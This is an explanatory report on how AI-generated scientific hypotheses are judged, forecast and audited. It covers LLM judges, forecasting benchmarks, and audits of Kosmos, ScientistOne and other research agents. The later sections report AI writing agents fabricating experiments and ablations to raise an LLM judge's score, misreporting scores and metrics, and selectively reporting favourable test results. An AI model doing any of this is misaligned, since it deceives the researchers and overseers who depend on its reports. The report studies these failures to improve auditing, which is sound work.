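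Some researchers conclude that a judge is good enough if it agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other. Liu and colleagues, who tested Astra on the InsightPro ideas, say that this level of agreement supports using it as a judge. *Navigating Ideation Space* makes a similar argument for its novelty measure. The measure's scores had a correlation of 0.37 with experts' average ratings on the 98 proposals that *Ground, Iterate, Trace* reanalyzed. *Navigating Ideation Space* describes this correlation as close to the practical upper bound.

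Noise in the experts' ratings explains part of a judge's low correlation with them. Huang calculates that a single NeurIPS reviewer's scores had a reliability of about 0.26 to 0.32. If the scientists in the large survey were no more reliable, even a perfect judge's correlation with them would be only 0.51 to 0.57. The best correlation in that survey, 0.35, looks less poor when compared with that limit instead of 1.

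But the less reliable the experts are, the easier it is to match their level of agreement. In the lung cancer study, a judge that assigned scores at random would have passed this test.

The correlation of 0.37 may also be well below the highest achievable. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* estimates the reliability of the averaged novelty ratings at 0.415, so a perfect judge's correlation with them could reach √0.415, or 0.64. But the 95 percent interval for the reliability runs from 0.11 to 0.61, which puts the maximum correlation anywhere from 0.34 to 0.78. A correlation of 0.37 could therefore be as good as possible, or less than half the maximum.

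Such uncertainty supports the opposite conclusion, that nobody can certify an automated judge by its agreement with noisy experts. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for planning experiments, LLM judges ranking AI models agreed with each of two experts at least about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But the correlation between the experts was 0.60, with a 95 percent interval from −0.26 to 0.91, so matching it is only weak evidence that the judges are reliable.

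More experts would solve this part of the problem. If one expert's reliability is r, the average of k experts has a reliability of:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For experts' average rating to reach a reliability of 0.9, a laboratory would need seven experts if the correlation between two experts' ratings is 0.57, and 26 if it is 0.26. Hiring that many is expensive, but they would only have to rate a sample of hypotheses. If enough experts take part, the laboratory can therefore use agreement with them to show that an automated judge reproduces their shared opinion.

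Agreement between experts does not show that their shared opinion is right. Cortes and Lawrence describe two committees that both accept papers based on how many references they include, which would make the committees consistent but not correct. They also argue that if errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be better, because they do not exclude the same kind of work every time. By this reasoning, an automated judge could agree with experts as well as another expert does and still do more harm than a group of experts. Several biologists would probably overlook different good targets, while a single model scoring every list might keep overlooking the same kind.

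Scoring a judge by its agreement with experts also penalises it when it is right and they are wrong, as happened to Astra in the first round of marking. The physicists could settle those cases by redoing the calculation, but settling a disagreement about a liver target requires an experiment.

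## Do high scores predict what happens when a hypothesis is tested?

Choosing experiments by score is useful only if highly rated hypotheses do better in tests than poorly rated ones. Few studies check this, because it requires testing the poorly rated hypotheses too. Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's proposals, for example, cover only a handful of favorites. The most thorough check so far comes from AI research, where 43 researchers spent about 4,400 hours carrying out ideas that experts had already scored.

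### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) took its ideas from an earlier study in which experts had scored the written proposals. All the ideas were about natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, and most were for new ways of prompting a language model. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24.

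Each of the 43 researchers named some preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without learning who or what had written it. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a four-page paper, which took 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The scores run from 1 to 10:

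| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | Change | AI ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

Before the work, the AI ideas had a statistically significant lead on all four measures. Afterwards they trailed on all four, but by margins that could be due to chance in a sample of 43. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not whether the human ideas were better.

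A stricter second panel cannot explain this, since it would have marked down the human ideas as well. Careless work on the AI ideas is also an unlikely explanation, because reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Six AI ideas had called for people to judge the outputs, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving these six out did not change the conclusions.

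The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation, which is that people who read only a proposal often assumed it would work when they scored it. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough." Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the first panel had rarely mentioned.

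Suppose one idea has a 10 percent chance of working and would be worth 9 points if it did, while another has a 50 percent chance and would be worth 6 points. A reviewer who assumes both will work prefers the first. But if failures are worth nothing, the first is worth 0.9 points on average and the second is worth 3.

An LLM judge that matched the first panel's scores would have made the same mistake. Si and colleagues also found that scores from before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and that the correlation was moderately negative for the excitement scores of AI ideas. A score given before testing, whether by an expert or a machine, was therefore a poor guide to how these projects turned out.

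The study covers one kind of research and uses ideas from a 2024 model. Newer generators may propose ideas that do better when tested. The study's final scores are also opinions, although they are informed by results.

### Forecasting machine-learning results

A model can forecast the result of testing a hypothesis instead of rating the hypothesis's merit. The experiment shows whether the forecast was right, so researchers can train models on past results and count the wrong forecasts. Machine learning is a convenient field to start with because thousands of its papers report results on shared benchmarks.

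*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, would do better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 such pairs and able to look up papers chose correctly for 64.4 percent of the NLP pairs, beating 25 human experts by a wide margin.

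Much smaller models can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public NLP leaderboards and used most of them to train eight-billion-parameter models. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The best trained model scored 77.1 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5, which had no special training.

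The advantage mostly disappeared outside NLP. On leaderboards for other tasks, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, the same small model scored 45.7 percent and GPT-5 scored 46.0. The best of the other trained versions reached 49.1. These pairs were probably harder, because they included near ties that the NLP test left out. But the NLP test drew on many of the same leaderboards as the training data, so the model could have learned which kinds of method tend to do well on each.

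It may also have learned to favor newer methods. On the pairs with the largest gaps in performance, nearly all of the trained models did better when the newer idea had won. One version gave an idea's recency as a reason for its choices, although the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods are often better, but this shortcut would not help a laboratory choose among candidates generated at the same time.

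Choosing the better of two ideas also doesn't show how much better it is. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models predict the size of the effect as well. Three models proposed changes to working machine-learning programs, made the changes and ran training with the modified programs, which gave 269 usable ideas with a measured effect. Five current models then predicted each new score from the task, the existing code, the idea and the code change.

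Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82 percent of the ideas. Its R² was 0.49, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.70 between predicted and actual changes. Bansal and colleagues explain that if predictions and outcomes roughly follow a bell curve, the idea with the highest prediction in a long list will on average achieve 70 percent of the best idea's gain over the average idea.

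That figure may be optimistic for a real list of proposals. Half of the prompts were for changes that would make the program worse, which spreads the outcomes and probably makes them easier to tell apart. But the models showed no sign of favoring their own ideas, so a generator may be less biased when it forecasts a number than when it rates merit.

When Opus 5.5 predicted that an idea would raise the score by 1 standard deviation, the real gain was about 0.8 on average, so anyone who chose ideas by these forecasts should have expected slightly less than the model predicted. The 0.8 is R² divided by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report (0.49/0.61). They conclude that all five models underestimate large effects. For ideas that raised the score by 2 standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. That comparison starts from the real result, which a laboratory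 doesn't yet have when it uses a prediction to choose an idea.

### Choosing experiments with feedback

Forecasts are easier to use when each result can inform the next choice. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight machine-learning problems. Each model or expert designed experiments one at a time and saw each result before designing the next, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. The best expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

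The models did this even though their forecasts weren't especially accurate. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the results of earlier experiments in the same series. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from assuming that the next score will equal the last one and the lowest error possible given the variation between repeated runs. A researcher who gets a result after every choice can correct a bad forecast quickly, but a validation agent gets no such feedback while scoring 300 untested targets in one morning.

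The problems also came with a clear measure of success, which exploratory research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, fell by about half, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

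### Knowing which forecasts to trust

Both models and experts find it hard to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025, by which time the models' training data had ended. Each question describes an experiment, and the respondent predicts its outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation. Fifteen models answered between 14 and 26 percent of the questions correctly, and experts working in their own subfields answered about 20 percent correctly.

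Even these figures slightly overstate the models' predictive ability. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options make up 40 percent of the set, so guessing on those alone would give an overall accuracy of 10 to 13 percent. Relevant background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three points, but accuracy usually fell when the models wrote their own background notes. The models had no web search, because they could have used it to find the published answers.

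The experts were much better than the models at recognizing which outcomes they could predict. Experts and models both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the questions they rated lowest to about 80 percent on those they rated highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent regardless of their ratings.

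This ability is closely related to calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the forecasts it makes with 80 percent confidence come true. To see why calibration matters, suppose two forecasters each predict the results of 100 experiments and get 20 right. Both say they are 80 percent sure of ten forecasts and doubtful about the rest.

| Forecaster | Right among the 10 confident forecasts | Right among the other 90 | Total right |
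|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Uncalibrated | 2 | 18 | 20 |

The two forecasters are equally accurate, but only the first helps a laboratory set priorities. The laboratory could rely on the first forecaster's ten confident forecasts and save its experiments for the other 90, where the outcome is uncertain and a result would teach it more. The second forecaster's confidence contains no information, so the laboratory would have to treat all 100 forecasts alike.

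Overconfidence alone is a smaller problem because it can be corrected. If a forecaster says it is 95 percent sure of each of ten forecasts and eight come true, the laboratory can treat its 95 percent as 80 percent. Such a correction would not help with the models in SciPredict, because their ratings did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration alone is not enough either. If 30 of the 300 fibrosis targets would work, a forecaster that gave every target a 10 percent chance would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing five.

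Even the experts could sort only a minority of the questions with confidence. They were right about 20 percent of the time overall and about 5 percent of the time on the questions they rated lowest, so at most about a fifth of the questions can have been in the group where they were right 80 percent of the time.

Sehwag and colleagues found that models were also more accurate on questions that experts had rated as predictable. A biologist could therefore help by marking which of a model's forecasts concern predictable outcomes, even without making any forecasts. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and later models may be better at estimating when their own forecasts are reliable.

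### Forecasting unpublished laboratory results

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models under more realistic conditions. An agent receives the full description of a set of experiments and has up to eight hours to rank them by result, using web search, scientific software and its own calculations. In one task, the agent ranks 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differ only in one additive by how much product they yield. There are 100 tasks based on recent papers and 16 based on unpublished experiments whose results no model could have seen.

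A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. Opus 5.5 had the highest average on the published tasks, 0.478, but it refused 56 of the 100, including every one in medicine, because its maker's safety filter flagged them as biological risks. A group studying fibrosis might therefore get no answer from the highest-scoring model. GPT-6 Astra attempted all 100 tasks and averaged 0.431. Across all models, the typical ranking put 64 percent of pairs in the right order.

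On the unpublished tasks, 12 of the 13 combinations of model and settings ranked the experiments significantly better than chance, so their skill is more than memory of published results. But it depended heavily on what the laboratory had measured. All 13 combinations scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking battery electrolytes from one series by how well they conduct ions. Their scores were only −0.55 to 0.07 when they ranked electrolytes from the same series by electrochemical window, the range of voltages the liquid can withstand.

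Astra typically worked almost five times as long at its highest effort setting as at its medium setting, with no detectable gain. Tu and colleagues found that agents whose rankings fell short had often run elaborate simulations of a quantity that was easy to compute but did not determine the result.

A second model's opinion would not have provided much reassurance either. The agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another, but only 0.33 with the measurements. Tu and colleagues attribute this to shared rules of thumb, such as assuming that more of some property always means a better result. If three models rank the same protein first, they may just be applying the same rule.

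### Forecasting how people respond

Some of the best forecasts are for experiments on people. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared AI and expert predictions for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's pooled forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, and the correlation for 119 experts' forecasts was 0.87. For the older GPT-3.5, it was 0.07.

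In 2026, *Nature* published a much broader test led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychologist at Harvard. Her team collected 70 US survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants, in which people read different messages and then answered questions. The team gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary respondents and asked it to estimate how they would answer after each message. They took the difference between its answers under two messages as its forecast of the effect.

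*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predicted effects and the actual effects, at least as good as that of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that had not been published and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

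The forecasts were better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to an article about the *Nature* study by Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. Researchers who used these predictions to decide how many participants to recruit would recruit too few, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. Bickley also notes that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

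A correlation across 70 different experiments may also overstate how well the model would choose within one project. Some kinds of experiment produce larger effects than others, and a forecaster can raise the correlation by knowing which. Ashokkumar's team also examined 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions aimed at the same outcome, much as the fibrosis group would compare many targets for one disease. The correlations were lower in the megastudies, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

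Field experiments, which take place in everyday settings, may be predictable too. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had an LLM predict the results of 276 of them, and it was about 78 percent accurate, according to *The AI interviewer*, a paper on interviews conducted by language models. The same paper describes an attempt to reproduce 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions are common in biology; for example, blocking protein X might reduce scarring at one dose but not at another, or only in livers that are already inflamed.

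### Rediscovering known findings

New experiments are expensive, so developers often test a system on discoveries that scientists have already made. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a cutoff date and a model whose training data end before it.
2. Block the system's access to anything published after that date.
3. Give it a topic and have it propose or score hypotheses.
4. Compare its output with what scientists went on to publish.

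Ke and colleagues tested BioDisco this way twice. In the first test, the system could read papers published up to December 2022 and used a model whose training data ended in 2021. It wrote hypotheses on 134 topics from papers published in August 2023. BioDisco's hypotheses had a median similarity in meaning of 0.68 to the published ones, as measured by software, compared with 0.34 between published hypotheses on unrelated topics.

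Much of that difference may only show that BioDisco stayed on topic. Similarity scores can also fail to separate a right hypothesis from a wrong one, since "protein X promotes scarring" and "protein X prevents scarring" differ by only one word.

The second test did check the direction of the claim. BioDisco received 300 pairs, such as a gene and a disease, and had to predict whether their relation was positive or negative. The correct answers came from later papers. BioDisco was right for 90 percent of the chemical-gene pairs, 82 percent of the disease-gene pairs, and 83 percent of the gene-gene pairs.

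These are good results for a question where guessing would score about 50 percent. But Ke and colleagues left out pairs with no relation, because they designed BioDisco to propose relations, not to rule them out. Every link in the test was therefore a real discovery, and a system that accepted every proposed link would have lost no points. A validation agent has to reject links that do not exist, and this test did not measure BioDisco's ability to do that.

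Adding false hypotheses would make the test more useful, but it is hard to know which hypotheses are false. A proposed drug target may be missing from later papers because it failed or because nobody tried it. Those papers also over-represent ideas that already seemed promising, since scientists choose what to test. An agent could therefore do well by learning what scientists find promising, but those judgments proved unreliable when Si and colleagues had the ideas carried out.

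Even a perfect rediscovery test could not show that a new hypothesis is true, because it measures an agent's success rate on past questions. Applying that rate to protein X assumes that protein X resembles those questions, an assumption that becomes weaker the more original the hypothesis is. If an agent has been right 80 percent of the time, its approval is evidence for the protein X hypothesis, but its record can't show whether this is one of the cases it gets wrong.

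### Where forecasting works

No field is simply predictable or unpredictable. Most of these studies found large differences within the same area of research:

| What the models forecast | Where they did well | Where they did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The better of two AI methods (Mule and colleagues) | 77% on NLP leaderboards, after training | 46–49% on other leaderboards |
| The effect of changing a machine-learning program (Bansal and colleagues) | R² of 0.81 for Astra on one task with tabular data | R² of 0.02 for Astra on classifying leaves |
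| Laboratory rankings (Tu and colleagues) | 0.89 to 0.95 for conductivity | −0.55 to 0.07 for electrochemical window |
| Results in psychology (*The AI interviewer*) | 76% of main effects recovered | 47% of interactions recovered |

Tu and colleagues found no detectable difference in scores between chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, but average scores on individual tasks ranged from −0.16 to 0.70. A laboratory therefore needs to know how well a model forecasts the kind of measurement the laboratory plans to make, and learns little from the model's overall performance in a field such as biology.

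Forecasts seem to be most accurate when a model has seen many similar results, as with NLP leaderboards. Survey experiments may be easier to forecast because they measure the average response of many people to a text, and language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing. These explanations are plausible, but no study has isolated them.

Neuroscience also looks promising. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) found that models predicted results better than experts did. Tu and colleagues caution that in most tests of this type, models answer a single question without tools, so the tests measure what a model already knows.

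The laboratory rankings are the most relevant evidence for the fibrosis group. If we apply the bell-curve estimate to Astra's average of 0.431, testing its top-ranked target would give the group about 43 percent of the advantage that the best target has over an average one. That is well above the zero expected from a random choice. But 0.431 is an average over very different tasks. If scarring in liver cells is as hard to predict as an electrochemical window, Astra's top-ranked target could be no better than one chosen at random.

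## How do false claims get past validation?

A score that forecasts well on average can still pass a hypothesis that rests on a false claim. This often happens because the validation agent never sees the material that would expose the error. An LLM judge may read the generator's page about protein X without reading the studies it cites, the data behind its numbers or the code that analyzed them. The errors that survive differ mainly in what a checker would need to see:

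| Error | Example on a page about protein X | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | The page cites a liver study that nobody wrote | A search of publication databases |
| Misused reference | The study exists, but it measured kidneys | The full text of the study |
| Unsupported inference | Scarred livers contain more protein X, so protein X causes scarring | Knowledge of what such evidence can establish |
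| Chance pattern | Protein X rises with scarring in four tissue samples | The data, and how often random proteins do as well |
| Misreported experiment | The page describes an analysis that nobody ran, or that somebody ran differently | The code and the logs, which record what the system did |

### Invented references and misused ones

Many AI-written papers contain invented references, even though these should be the easiest of these errors to catch, because a program can look up a reference in seconds. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers by five AI systems that carry out research and write up the results. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as finding the cheapest way to send data across cloud networks. The team searched publication databases for every reference, and people checked the ones the software flagged.

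Two of the five systems wrote references from the language model's memory, and both invented some. DeepScientist had the most, with 42 of its 201 references matching no real publication, while AI-Researcher invented 21 of 222. AI Scientist-v2 and the team's own system, ScientistOne, took their references from a database and invented none. The fifth system, AutoResearchClaw, had three bad entries out of 196. All three were the same real paper under a wrong title, which came from a list that people had compiled.

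A reference that passes this check may still not support the claim. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built that starts from a published paper and tries to improve on its method. They examined three of the system's papers and found no invented references, but the system had cited some real ones where they were irrelevant. They attribute this to the system having read only the abstracts of the papers it added. A validation agent that reads only abstracts could easily miss the same errors. ScientistOne's built-in checker compares citations with abstracts, so its clean record on invented references does not rule out misused ones.

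At a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, the developer of a system that proposes astrophysics hypotheses described a harder case to catch, in which the system attributed fabricated content to a real paper. This happened even though the system stores an exact quote from the source with every claim it extracts, and a separate agent audits the claims. Checking the quotes did not reveal the problem, probably because the false content entered later, when the system wrote its predictions.

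Only comparing predictions with each other revealed the error. If two predictions cite the same paper for conflicting findings, at least one of them is probably wrong. The developer has since made this comparison a mandatory step, but it works only for papers the system cites more than once, and it would miss a false finding that the system repeated consistently.

### When the parts are right but the conclusion is not

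Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and spends up to 12 hours proposing hypotheses and testing them against the data. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in the final reports links to a paper or an analysis, so readers can trace any statement, but few could trace them all. At the team's estimate of 15 minutes per paper for an expert, just reading the papers would take 375 hours.

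To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts did not see the code or papers behind the statements. They ran their own analyses or searched the literature, and marked each statement as supported or refuted. The percentages that Mitchener and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

| Basis of the statement | Supported | Share |
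|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The overall figure overstates how reliable Kosmos is on synthesis statements, which matter most to a validation agent because a new hypothesis usually combines findings into a claim that none of them makes alone. The synthesis figure is also the least certain. It is based on only 19 statements, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent. Some of the refuted statements may not be clear mistakes, because an expert who chose a different but equally defensible analysis could get a different result.

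One of the paper's seven discoveries contains an error of inference. Kosmos received measurements of small molecules in the brains of 17 mice, some of them in a cooled state that protects the brain from injury, and was asked to find changes in metabolism that might explain the protection. In the cooled mice, levels of several raw materials for nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had fallen, while levels of several finished nucleotides had risen. Kosmos inferred that the cells were recycling old material. Human researchers had reached the same view in a then-unpublished study, and Kosmos's estimates for the top 15 molecules matched theirs almost exactly.

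Kosmos then tried to rule out the other explanation, that the cells were making more nucleotides from scratch. It found no strong correlation between the nucleotides and the ingredients for making new ones, and concluded that recycling was the more likely cause. But the data measured only how much of each molecule was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it or using it up. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos's conclusion is not definitive.

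Neither of the usual checks would have caught the error. Rerunning the code would confirm the correlations, and reading the cited papers would confirm that cells recycle nucleotides in the cold. To catch the error, a checker would also have to know that this type of measurement cannot settle the question. Similarly, the errors that human reviewers caught most often in the astrophysics system were superficial analogies, in which two findings shared terms but involved different physics.

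### Testing Kosmos against random genes

A pattern can also be present in the data and still mean nothing. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently audited three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed from public radiation biology datasets. They rebuilt each analysis, then repeated it with randomly chosen genes to create a null model, which shows the results that chance alone would produce in the same data. As in POPPER's ZAP70 test, an ordinary p-value can mislead here because gene expression levels tend to rise and fall in groups.

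Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA damage response genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. The dataset had complete measurements for only four cell lines. Across these, the correlation was −0.40, so the lines with more active genes responded slightly less. Of 10,000 random sets of five genes, 75.6 percent gave a correlation at least as strong, whether positive or negative.

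Simple arithmetic gives almost the same figure. Nusrat and Nusrat used Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks. If d is the difference between a cell line's two ranks and n is the number of lines, then without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For four lines, the rank correlation ρ is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. For example, if the lines ranked 1, 2, 3 and 4 for gene activity ranked 4, 2, 1 and 3 for p53 response, the squared differences would be 9, 0, 4 and 1, which add up to 14, so ρ would be −0.40. Four lines can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 18 of those (75 percent) give a correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction.

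Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 orders, and two of those give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative. Even a perfect correlation would therefore occur by chance 8 percent of the time. That is above the usual 5 percent threshold, so four cell lines could not have established this hypothesis whichever genes Kosmos had chosen. A validation agent could have rejected the evidence by counting the samples. The small sample also means that the audit does not show the hypothesis is false, although Nusrat and Nusrat call it false. A study with more cell lines could still find a link.

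Kosmos also proposed that the activity of 12 genes predicts how soon prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. In data from 248 patients, a score based on these genes had a concordance index of 0.613, meaning that it correctly picked which of two patients' cancer returned first about 61 percent of the time. Only 1.7 percent of 5,000 random 12-gene scores did as well.

The score did less well on the second measure, the hazard ratio, which shows how the risk of recurrence changes when the score rises by one unit. The hazard ratio was 2.46, but 37 percent of the random scores had an effect at least as large. A standard test still gave the result a p-value of 0.007, which many validation agents would accept as strong evidence. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that random sets of genes can also predict recurrence because many genes are linked to how fast tumor cells divide. They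 call the result uncertain, which seems fair. A hazard ratio also depends on how widely a score varies between patients, so it is a rougher basis for comparison than the concordance index.

The remaining hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before irradiation would predict how strongly certain groups of genes responded in 16 breast cancer cell lines. The correlation for OGT was 0.23, which 34 percent of 10,000 random genes matched or exceeded. For CDO1 it was 0.70, which only 0.39 percent of random genes matched or exceeded. The CDO1 claim is the only one the audit clearly supports.

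Even this support is limited, because the audit used the same data where Kosmos had found CDO1, and a wide search can turn up flukes. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes did as well as CDO1. The next step would be to test CDO1 in other cells.

Three hypotheses are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is wrong, but the method is useful more widely because, once someone has chosen the comparison, a program can run it for every hypothesis that comes with data. Choosing the comparison takes some care. Nusrat and Nusrat note that their random sets treat genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same pathway act together.

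An LLM judge that read only the text would probably have missed the problem with the p53 hypothesis. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that Kosmos based its case on the familiar fact that a cell has to detect damage before p53 can respond. That would make the hypothesis sound plausible whatever the four cell lines showed.

### Experiments that did not happen as described

Miyai and colleagues compared their system's papers with its code and result files, and found descriptions of experiments that the system had never run. They had explicitly told the writing agent not to include such results. The invented experiments were in supporting analyses rather than the main results, where readers would be most likely to notice them.

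Automated feedback made the problem worse. When an LLM judge flagged that a paper needed more ablation studies, experiments that change or remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, the writing agent often made them up, and the paper's score from the judge went up. Similarly, if the fibrosis group's validation agent flagged that the case for protein X lacked a control analysis, a generator could make one up.

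The highest scores did not go to the most accurate papers either. For one of the starting papers, a team member selected a version that an AI reviewer had scored 6 out of 10. The team read other versions, scored 6.25 and 6.50, closely and found that they contained more hallucinated claims. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general danger that text written to score well with AI reviewers can be accepted without sound content.

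Miyai and colleagues found that the writing agent, even when told not to invent results, still tended to do so unless it also received a detailed, well-organized summary of the real ones. The summary reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Sometimes a paper wrongly describes an experiment that was actually run. In their audit of 75 papers, Meng and colleagues reran each system's final program to see whether it reproduced the score in the paper. They also had a language model check the paper's description of the method against the code several times, and took the majority verdict.

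| System | Reported score reproduced | Described method matched the code |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

The team left three papers per system out of the score check because the scores for one problem depend on the computer's speed. Some failures also have innocent causes. Several of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because helper files were missing, and AI Scientist-v2 had trouble with the method check partly because its developers built it for a different type of task.

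Other failures would mislead any reader. One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a better score from a side experiment (25.39) instead of the final program's score (22.79). A DeepScientist paper treated a metric where lower is better as a score to maximize, which made the worst result look like the best.

AutoResearchClaw's descriptions were often wrong because the agent that wrote the paper never saw how the program worked. It received information about the experiments and filled in the rest, including the names of algorithms. An LLM judge that reads only the finished paper doesn't see how the program worked either, so it has no way to notice the errors.

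### What an auditor can see in the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, measured how much seeing the logs and code helps an automated auditor. They first studied how two systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, fail. The systems had to develop methods for classifying sequences of colored shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "accept if there are exactly three triangles and the fourth shape is red." The researchers invented the task so that it could not have been in any model's training data.

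In one experiment, researchers secretly mislabeled 20 or 30 percent of the test examples, so no method could be expected to score above 80 or 70 percent, respectively, without cheating or changing the data. Some papers reported higher scores. The systems had tested their methods on only part of the data, or on data they had generated themselves, and had left this out of the paper. They had not looked at the answers.

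Another experiment tested how the systems choose which results to report. Luo and colleagues gave them five versions of a project, ranked by development results. They then reversed the final test results, so that the version with the worst development results had the best test result. In a sound procedure, this change would not affect the choice, because a final test stops being an independent check once it influences which version is chosen. After the reversal, the share of trials in which Agent Laboratory picked the top-ranked version fell from 78.5 percent to 43.5 percent, and AI Scientist-v2 picked the lowest-ranked version nearly half the time. This resembles running many analyses and publishing only the one that came out best.

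A reader of the final paper sees one good result and no sign of the selection. To test whether an automated auditor could do better, the team assembled equal numbers of sound and flawed projects and wrote detection rules for five types of flaw. They then asked a language model to identify the flawed projects.

| What the auditor saw | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 53.7% | 0.42 |
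| The paper, logs and code | 81.5% | 0.81 |

Guessing would be right half the time. Together, the two measures imply that with only the paper, the auditor caught about a third of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound ones. With the logs and code, it caught nearly four in five of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged about one in six of the sound ones.

This is a large improvement. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with AI-generated papers, and a laboratory could require the same from its generator. But if flaws were less common, at one project in ten, about two-thirds of the projects the auditor flagged would be sound. The auditor also had rules written for the flaws it was looking for, some of which the researchers had planted. They caution that it may not recognize new flaws.

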